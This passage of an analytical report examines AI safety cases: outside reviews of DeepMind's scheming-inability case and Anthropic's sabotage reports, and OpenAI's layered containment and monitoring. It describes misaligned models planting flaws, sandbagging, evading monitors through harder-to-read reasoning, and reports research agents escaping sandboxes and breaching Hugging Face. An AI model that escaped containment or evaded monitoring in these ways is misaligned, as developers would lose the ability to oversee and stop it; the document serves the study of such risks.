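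Outsiders have challenged the safety case that Google DeepMind wrote about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same case that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse for RobotCorp. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues published it in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Its top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

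1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

H → (S and A); not (S and A); therefore not H.

This argument is deductive, but the completeness claim is implicit in its first line, because "needs both" covers every route by which the model could cause severe harm. That claim would be false if a single route did not require both abilities.

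DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing AI systems with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. DeepMind gave the model five stealth tasks and eleven situational-awareness tasks to show that it lacked these abilities.

### A review by six outsiders

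*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined this argument. Each member spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The team knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some members had never worked on a safety case. The team used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped devise. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

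The review went through these steps:

1. The team studied safety cases and the method.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. The team worked out what the case covered and which decision it supported. Two members checked the logic of one branch each, then criticised each other's work.
4. The team drew a model of the deployed system with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the safety monitors and the human reviewers.
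5. Members brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them.
6. They weighed the test results, read the literature that DeepMind cited and looked for counter-examples.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

Many of the objections in the final review already appeared in the reviewers' pooled notes from the first reading, and the more experienced reviewers had noticed more of them. A developer with little time could get part of the benefit of a full review by asking several experienced people to read a case separately.

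### What the case covered

Most of DeepMind's paper is about harm through scheming, but its top-level claim is not limited to scheming. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims. They recommended either narrowing the claim to scheming or adding arguments for the other routes to harm it covers.

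The reviewers could not tell whether the scheming case included human misuse or mistakes, and DeepMind's general safety framework did not settle the case's scope. The framework tests for three categories of risk: misuse, machine learning research and development, and misalignment. A risk can fall between these categories, for example when someone misuses a model that is also scheming. The framework also leaves out mistakes and harmful interactions among many agents, which other DeepMind research lists as kinds of risk.

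DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose work includes Android, Search and Gmail. A bad change to one of those products could affect billions of people, so the wider meaning requires much stronger evidence.

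### Routes that may need neither ability

DeepMind had considered three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers developed four routes of their own:

- A misaligned model weakens the company's safety systems during routine work, and a later model takes advantage of this.
- Employees hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand or control it.
- A misaligned model learns about its surroundings over many tasks and combines steps that each look harmless.
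- An employee gives an agent too much access by mistake, and the agent causes severe harm.

In the reviewers' example of an employee's mistake, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to live service. The agent changes a configuration, the automatic checks pass, and a colleague approves the change. Under normal variations in load, the new settings bring down cloud services that payment processors, airlines and hospitals depend on. The reviewers thought stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but that it needs neither. In their judgement, the scenario is moderately plausible.

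DeepMind could answer that an agent that makes an honest mistake is not scheming. This example therefore counts against the top-level claim as worded, but not against the narrower claim that most of the paper defends.

The model that learns about its surroundings is a more direct challenge, because it is scheming. The reviewers argue that the software around a model can supply part of both abilities. The model learns about its situation from prompts and stored notes, and monitors that check each step separately may miss a harmful sequence. DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself. A defender could reply that a model that uses stored notes against its developer is situationally aware, wherever it got the facts, but then DeepMind would have to test the model with its notes, tools and memory, since that is the system employees would use.

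As a repair, the reviewers recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities. That would be enough if every route to severe harm needs at least one of them:

H → (S or A); not S and not A; therefore not H.

The coding agent would still be outside the argument, because it could cause the outage with neither.

### Whether accidents count as counter-examples

The reviewers also looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both harms came from access to live systems and the failure of ordinary controls, and the reviewers point out that neither required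 any skill at hiding.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it is not a counter-example on their definition. The CrowdStrike outage probably is one, since the reviewers cite losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The article behind that figure reported that the outage could cost the UK up to £2.3 billion, so the UK loss may have been lower, but the outage was worldwide.

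Both events were accidents, and DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. But one of its supporting claims, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, was not limited to deliberate harm. The CrowdStrike outage refutes that claim as written. DeepMind could reply that Google's oversight is better than CrowdStrike's, but it did not describe Google's oversight in enough detail to show this.

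Accidents are weaker evidence about sabotage because a saboteur, unlike an engineer who makes a mistake, has a plan to conceal and may have to get several suspicious steps past colleagues. Companies also make a huge number of changes, so an occasional disaster does not mean any one saboteur would have a good chance of success.

Even so, accidents suggest that a saboteur may need less stealth than DeepMind assumed. A colleague who checks a change cannot see the motive behind it, so if an honest error can pass, a deliberate one that looks the same can too. Writing a plausible error also takes less skill than deceiving colleagues for months. An AI agent can also try more often. If colleagues miss 1% of serious flaws, each check is independent, and an agent plants 100 flaws, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Colleagues would catch about 99, which should make them suspicious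 unless the flaws look like ordinary bugs.

The reviewers briefly mention a closer match, the case of the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed enormous unauthorised positions. He wanted to make a profit, but he deliberately deceived the bank's controls. A defender of DeepMind's premise could say that he was one of the rare people with exceptional stealth. But if everyone who succeeds counts as exceptional by definition, no counter-example is possible, and the premise no longer sets a level to test a model against.

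DeepMind's cited sources do not fill this gap. DeepMind labelled its evidence on oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also describes failures that do not require it, such as a model that exploits flaws in how its developer rewards it.

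### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. The reviewers wrote one about DeepMind's tests, one about human oversight and one about evidence that DeepMind had left out.

In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks, the model mainly has to notice that it must edit a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They also asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found that two of the five stealth tasks gave the claim meaningful support and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the highest level of stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use.

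The counter-case on oversight starts with details DeepMind did not specify, such as who reviews the model's work, how quickly reviewers can intervene and who can shut the model down. AI systems act faster than employees and can produce more output than anyone can read, and many copies of a model may share the same fault. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

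The remaining objection is that tests of a product are not enough to justify deploying it. A result for one version may not hold for the next, a model with access to the testing software could interfere with it, and commercial pressure could weaken oversight. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices must also provide evidence about their processes and management.

A counter-case is easier to write than a safety case. The reviewers gave six objections to the tests and held that any one, if strong enough, would defeat DeepMind's claim. They did not try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm. This approach is fair when the developer has the burden of proof, but it does not establish how dangerous the system is.

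### What the outsiders added

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters from their check of the logic and marked ten, about oversight and the tests, as doubts that DeepMind had already recorded. The reviewers added all four defeaters against the top-level claim and the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. In this one example, the developer had seen many weaknesses in its evidence, but the outside reviewers raised most of the doubts about how it had divided the problem.

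The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as a research exercise, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, some of the gaps they found, such as the lack of a full record of hazards, are not failings. DeepMind may also have had documents it did not publish. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

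With closer contact, the six reviewers might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis before going further. They also ran out of time to examine some doubts from their first reading, including whether DeepMind's argument was really about control, since it depends heavily on oversight. No second team reviewed the same case, so nobody knows what they missed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

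METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with much more access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as models planting flaws in code or sabotaging decisions within a government.

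For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, and answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it could interview only one employee to check the answers.

METR's access led to an important correction that reviewers with only the published report could not have made. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. During the review, METR's list of issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new.

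METR paid less attention to completeness. It agreed that low risk on all nine routes means low sabotage risk overall, and found the reasoning and information behind that claim sufficient. It does not describe a search for a tenth route. Its closest objection concerned a gap within a route already on the list: Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might carry out safety research badly and neglected how it might steer researchers towards the wrong projects.

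In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which considered eight routes and no longer included leaks that sabotage the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again rates the completeness claim as sufficient. Dropping leaks may be harmless, since METR had agreed in 2025 that they added little risk, but the review does not discuss the change.

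METR did find other omissions. The new report left out an assumption stated in the 2025 report, that no other major developer uses Claude at scale. Safeguards might be weaker at those developers, and METR thought the argument about sabotage there would be much weaker if the assumption were false. Anthropic had also argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR objected that they could also come from other stages of training, but withdrew this objection after Anthropic revised the report. The revision allowed METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones.

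METR also thought that Anthropic had too little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five originally said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which left no one in the survey who believed this. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

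Another METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), found a clearer omission from a list of routes. It objects that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

As a condition of access, Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. METR also reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the model had changed. METR wants to limit companies' control over such reviews to redactions. Companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although METR says that this pilot project was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

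DeepMind's reviewers found serious problems of scope with little access. METR had a lot of access and was better able to correct the evidence. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two organisations reviewed different reports in different ways, but it suggests that reviewers with private information still need to search separately for missing routes.

### Language models as challengers

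A language model can suggest dozens of defeaters in a few minutes. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to suggest defeaters for claims from a report by Hardens, a project on safety software for nuclear reactors. Both models listed core risks such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Gemini's list also included possible flaws in the logic of the safety argument, and ChatGPT's included other problems, such as poor version control.

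Bloomfield then used the overlap to estimate the total number of defeaters, with a method biologists use to count fish. If one list has n₁ items, the other has n₂, and m are on both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. This gave about 70 for the full lists of around 40, and about 30 for the top 20. Bloomfield calls these figures "not meaningful". The method assumes that the lists are independent, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same text. If so, they would tend to make the same suggestions and miss the same defeaters, which would make the estimate too low.

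The models missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they identified its general class. He did not measure what share of their suggestions were sound or whether the suggestions helped people find more defeaters. He warns that long, persuasive lists can overwhelm reviewers and replace their own thinking. This was a small trial in early 2025, and current models may do better. For now, the trial supports using two models for a second opinion after people have made their own lists.

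### Reviewing the cyber template's list of risk models

A reader can apply a similar procedure to C3.x. Suppose a developer who wants to release an AI agent has filled in the cyber template with twelve risk models.

1. **Settle the terms.** The reviewers write down which decision the list supports, which system and users it covers, how long it has to hold, and how much harm is unacceptable. If the developer has not said, they ask or state their own definition.
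2. **Make separate lists.** Before reading the developer's twelve risk models, each reviewer writes down possible routes to harm. At least one of them should know how real attackers work.
3. **Compare.** They combine their lists and mark every route that the developer does not have.
4. **Ask for reasons.** For each of these routes, the developer explains whether it considered the route and why it left it out.
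5. **Attack the shortcuts.** If the developer tested only the "easiest" risk models, the reviewers look for a system that failed an easy task but helped with a harder one. A counter-example has to match the claim it is meant to refute, including any conditions about intent, oversight and the size of the harm.
6. **Write a counter-case.** They set out the best argument that the twelve risk models are not enough.
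7. **Respond and repeat.** The developer adds a risk model, narrows its claim, supplies evidence or accepts a residual doubt. The reviewers then check what changed.

The fourth step might produce these exchanges.

| Route the reviewers found | Developer's answer | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a website with requests | Attackers can already buy this cheaply. | They check the price and whether the agent would allow larger attacks. If not, they accept the omission. |
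| The agent guesses a password without permission | The loss-of-control branch covers it. | They look for the sub-claim in that branch. If it is not there, C1.1 needs a new sub-claim or a narrower scope. |
| A stolen password gives access to a flaw inside a network | We tested phishing and flaw-finding separately. | They ask for a test of the two together. |
| A method of attack that governments keep secret | The national authority would not discuss it. | They record a residual doubt and the name of the person who accepts it. |

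If the reviewers find no important omission, the developer can cite their search as evidence for C3.x. The record of the search should include who took part, how long they worked, what information they had and which areas they did not examine, so that later readers can tell whether "we found nothing" came from four person-months of work or one afternoon.

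## The view that safeguards must cover risks nobody listed

Even a list that survives independent review may omit a route to harm, but some precautions work without a list. The family in the flooded house could have limited the damage by turning off the water at the mains before leaving, even though nobody had thought a pipe might freeze. On this view, a developer who cannot list every route to harm should use precautions of the same kind. Containment (cutting a system off from the networks and machines it does not need), monitoring and restricted access can stop an attack that no one foresaw.

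### From inability to safeguards in cyber risk

The developer has the burden of proof, so an inability argument fails once tests can no longer rule out the capability, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

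By 1 September it had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks that exploited them. The UK's AI Security Institute had already reported in April and May that models had completed a full simulated attack on a network. By November OpenAI had also rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical, according to a headline summary beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI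 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High, the level below Critical, until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The argument therefore has to cover training, which the cyber template left out.

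In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected this change but warned that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

### What a barrier can do without a list

The cyber template had no clear place for the agent that guesses an administrator's password to finish a report. If the agent runs on computers with no connection to the other firm, it cannot reach the server, whatever made it try. The same barrier would stop a confused agent, an agent with hidden aims and an agent following a malicious employee's instructions, so the developer does not need a separate risk model for each.

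Monitoring can also look for outcomes instead of specific methods of attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated investigators that look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Getting in with a guessed password counts as unauthorized access even if nobody had listed password guessing as a risk. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could try anything, listed or not. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

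A barrier protects only against harm that has to pass through it. Cutting off the network does not stop a model from giving researchers bad advice, and vetting customers does not stop an agent from acting on its own initiative. A developer who relies on barriers therefore still needs a completeness claim, but it changes from "we have listed every route to harm" to "every route to serious harm meets a barrier that would stop it".

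The new claim is easier to support where the developer built the system's surroundings. Engineers can inspect every network connection in a computer cluster, but no one could do the same for every plan an attacker might form. The developer loses much of this advantage once customers use the system on their own computers.

### OpenAI's layers and stages

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

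OpenAI's first guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, test the containment by trying to break it themselves, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. If a monitor detects something serious, it should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

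OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended this scheme in November to the whole period from training to public release. It has four layers, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

- Alignment is training that makes the model behave as its developers intend.
- Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks that the model can reach.
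- Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions, and stop the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and response find abnormal behaviour so that staff can investigate and intervene.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage begins.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
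|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train, test and use it in isolated environments. | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work outside the sandbox. | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it more broadly. | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

During research, OpenAI does not trust alignment enough to rely on it, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. But an employee's assistant is less useful without that access. Once deployed internally, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞. Safety then depends more on alignment, which is probably the hardest layer to verify. So before a model leaves the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment, partly by replaying records of internal coding work. Before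 public release, it reviews the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models.

This divides the top-level claim differently from the cyber template, which takes one route to harm at a time. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage also went route by route, and the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a couple of pages of argument for each of nine pathways. For OpenAI's research stage, a division by layer might look like this:

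- T: Training this model does not pose unacceptable risk.
- L1: The model rarely attempts anything harmful.
- L2: When it does, containment keeps it away from outside systems.
- L3: When containment fails, monitors and staff stop the model before it does serious harm.

The parts also combine differently. When an author divides a claim by route, one false sub-claim can be enough for disaster, because an attacker needs only one route. With layers, an attempt has to get past all of them. T therefore depends on a condition of this form:

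For every harmful attempt, L1 prevents it, or L2 contains it, or L3 stops it in time.

The main attraction of the approach is that a developer can be wrong about one layer and still be safe. But "every harmful attempt" includes attempts that nobody has imagined, and the developer can't test the layers on those. The argument also requires that the layers rarely fail on the same attempt.

### When layers fail together

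Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1% of harmful attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get through all three.

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers in 5% of cases, and that in the other 95% they fail independently as before. The share that gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is about fifty times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the figure only to about 5.0%.

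Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem. If independent failures were slightly less frequent, each layer could still miss exactly 10% of attempts while about 5.0% got past all three. A developer would have to test the layers together. In 1,000 trials, about one attempt would get through if the layers were independent, and about 50 would if they shared this weakness. The trials would also have to include the shared cause, which is difficult if nobody has thought of it.

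One possible shared cause is the model's own ability. According to InfoQ, the document that reports Astra's cyber capability also reports a substantial decline in the "monitorability" of its chain of thought, meaning that monitors can less reliably detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. A new model could therefore be both better at breaking out of containment and harder to monitor once it is out.

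AI models are also increasingly used as guards. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models, and it already uses teams of its strongest models to test its containment. If the models doing the guarding and testing were trained similarly to the model being guarded, they may all have the same blind spot.

The same dependence can arise within a single layer's evidence. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

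- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend largely on nobody having seen any subversion. Those claims are much weaker if nobody could detect the reasoning behind subversion. A fall in monitorability would therefore weaken three of the four claims at once.

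OpenAI has tried to remove some shared technical causes. It designed its network controls so that a break-in at one point does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks, and it removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output. 日本時事新聞 explains that Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier research models stop too. These measures do not deal with similar training, or with managers who neglect several layers for the same reason.

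An incident in September 2026 is some evidence that one layer of safeguards can make up for another's failure. Containment failed when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, but monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. A single success is little evidence of how often the layers would fail together. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

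### Harm that outruns detection

Monitoring helps only if people can act on it before the harm is done. Goemans and colleagues recorded this doubt as D2.1, and an incident in 2026 showed that it was justified. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week after it happened.

OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Because OpenAI expanded the system after this incident, the replay is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new. The September alert is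 stronger evidence because it came during a live run.

The response in September was much slower than the detection. A person began to review the alert three minutes after it arrived, but by 日本時事新聞's account the run went on for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Control Room's 35-second limit would not have prevented most of that delay, because it starts when someone gives the instruction to stop. Under a rule OpenAI set in August, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the September alert had that priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

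Whether a few hours is fast enough depends on the attack. Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage in 45 minutes. For a case that relies on monitoring, the developer has to show that:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm.

A developer can use drills to measure everything on the left. The time on the right is unknown for an unforeseen attack, but the developer can lengthen it, for example by limiting how much data an agent can send in an hour. Containment can also add time, even when it eventually fails. In the Hugging Face replay, the 30 hours between the alert and the breach would have been time to respond.

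After public release, OpenAI also relies on investigations of past incidents, which can combine signs of misuse from several accounts. These investigations can stop an attacker from continuing and improve future safeguards, but they cannot recover stolen data.

### Reasons to keep a model running

Goemans and colleagues' other doubt about monitoring, D2.2, was that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Safeguards add expense and delay even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers, and says that its stronger security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

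The people who decide when to stop also work for OpenAI. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and company leaders can accept or reject the advice, with oversight by a board committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), which assessed OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, stresses that employees decided how quickly to resume training and evaluating the models after only a partial repair. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that allegation yet.

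OpenAI can reply that it has repeatedly accepted such costs in 2026. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down. But they all concern training or a product not yet on sale, while D2.2 is about withdrawing a product that customers already pay for and depend on.

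A developer can also rely less on the judgement of people under pressure. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's system pauses the work automatically. An automatic pause is easier to accept in a research cluster than in a product, where a false alarm would cut off paying customers.

Outside scrutiny is another reply. OpenAI has given four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal models, data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi welcomes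 the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Even with full access, outsiders who publish a report months later cannot make a company stop a model today, though they can make it harder for the company to hide that it should have stopped the model.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

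*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer link claims in its safety case to indicators it monitors, so that a worrying change in an indicator triggers a revision of the argument. The cyber template's revision protocol already commits the developer to re-examine its case when a new risk appears, but someone first has to recognise the risk. With an indicator and threshold agreed in advance, the developer knows which claim to re-examine and when.

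A simpler version gives the safety case an expiry condition. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompts and surrounding software, and for a stated amount of extra training. Once the system has used up these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The expiry condition covers foreseeable improvement, while live indicators can also pick up unexpected changes.

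For a case built on layers, the indicators might look like this:

| Claim | Possible indicator | What would trigger a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Containment holds. | Escapes in tests and in use | Any escape |
| Monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. | Monitorability score | A clear fall from the score the case relied on |
| Staff stop a dangerous run in time. | Time from detection to shutdown | Any time above the stated limit |
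| The layers rarely fail together. | Attempts that pass several layers in joint tests | More than independent failures would explain |

Under these rules, Astra's lower monitorability would have reopened the claim about monitoring before any incident, and the September escape would have reopened the claims about containment and response time. OpenAI did much of this without a formal trigger when it paused training, investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

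A developer who derives indicators only from its list of risks will repeat the list's omissions. For example, a count of phishing attempts would not reveal an agent that guesses passwords. Counting outcomes, such as all unauthorized connections regardless of cause, avoids part of this problem because the count would include a new kind of attack if it involved a connection the monitors can see.

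## How often harm has come from outside the list

After an accident, investigators can check whether the people who wrote the safety case had listed the hazard that caused it. They may find any of three failures:

- **Missing:** nobody had put the hazard on the list.
- **Misjudged:** the authors had listed it but thought it less likely or less serious than it was.
- **Left open:** someone had listed or reported it, but nobody had finished dealing with it.

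A hazard is a decomposition gap only if it is missing from the list. Making the list longer doesn't help when a listed hazard was misjudged or left unresolved. The best-documented accidents often involve more than one of these failures, and it can be hard to tell which one caused the harm.

### The Nimrod and its open hazards

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped into a compartment next to one of the tanks and touched a hot-air duct. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

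The hazard, a fire caused by the duct, was on the list as H73. BAE Systems, which carried out the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave's executive summary confirms that H73 was one of these. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's project team the impression that the task was complete. The team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader afterwards said that the explosion had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

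But Haddon-Cave also writes that the safety case "missed the key dangers". A list can include a fire at the duct and still omit the most likely way for fuel to get there. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. He thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger from the refuelling equipment, which BAE had fitted permanently in about 1989, as well as the danger from the duct. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment.

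Whether the hazard was missing therefore depends on how finely one divides the list. The same problem arises in cyber risk, where the single entry "an agent gains unauthorized network access" covers many routes.

An explicit completeness claim would probably not have saved the aircraft. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, warns about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" but leave the details in a separate log. Anyone who checked that claim against BAE's reports would have found it false without having to imagine a new hazard, but nobody checked. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

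Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but part of it predated the permanent refuelling equipment, and the aircraft had since aged and been flown more intensively. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at its home base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew the document existed. Haddon-Cave wanted to bring the work back in-house, involve these people, and rename safety cases "risk cases" so that those writing them would stop assuming from the start that the system was safe.

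### A reactor accident that was half on the list

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk from nuclear power plants by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to a serious release of radioactivity and estimating the probability of each. Shortly before an accident tested this list, American nuclear engineers disagreed about whether it was complete.

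In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but judged that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The committee also held that no analyst could make such a set of sequences mathematically complete. It wanted analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the sequences they had left out added little to the risk. For the cyber template, this would replace "we have selected the right risk models" with a claim that all the other risk models together add little risk. That claim is more realistic, though a developer would still have to estimate a risk it has not examined.

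About six months after the committee reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

The 1975 study considered valves that fail to close, and it found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that most worried designers. It gave much less attention to operators who turn down a working safety system because they have misunderstood what is happening. So the list included the start of the accident but largely missed the response that made it serious. The study examined two plants of other designs, so it was not presented as an analysis of this reactor.

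### Hazard reviews in chemical plants

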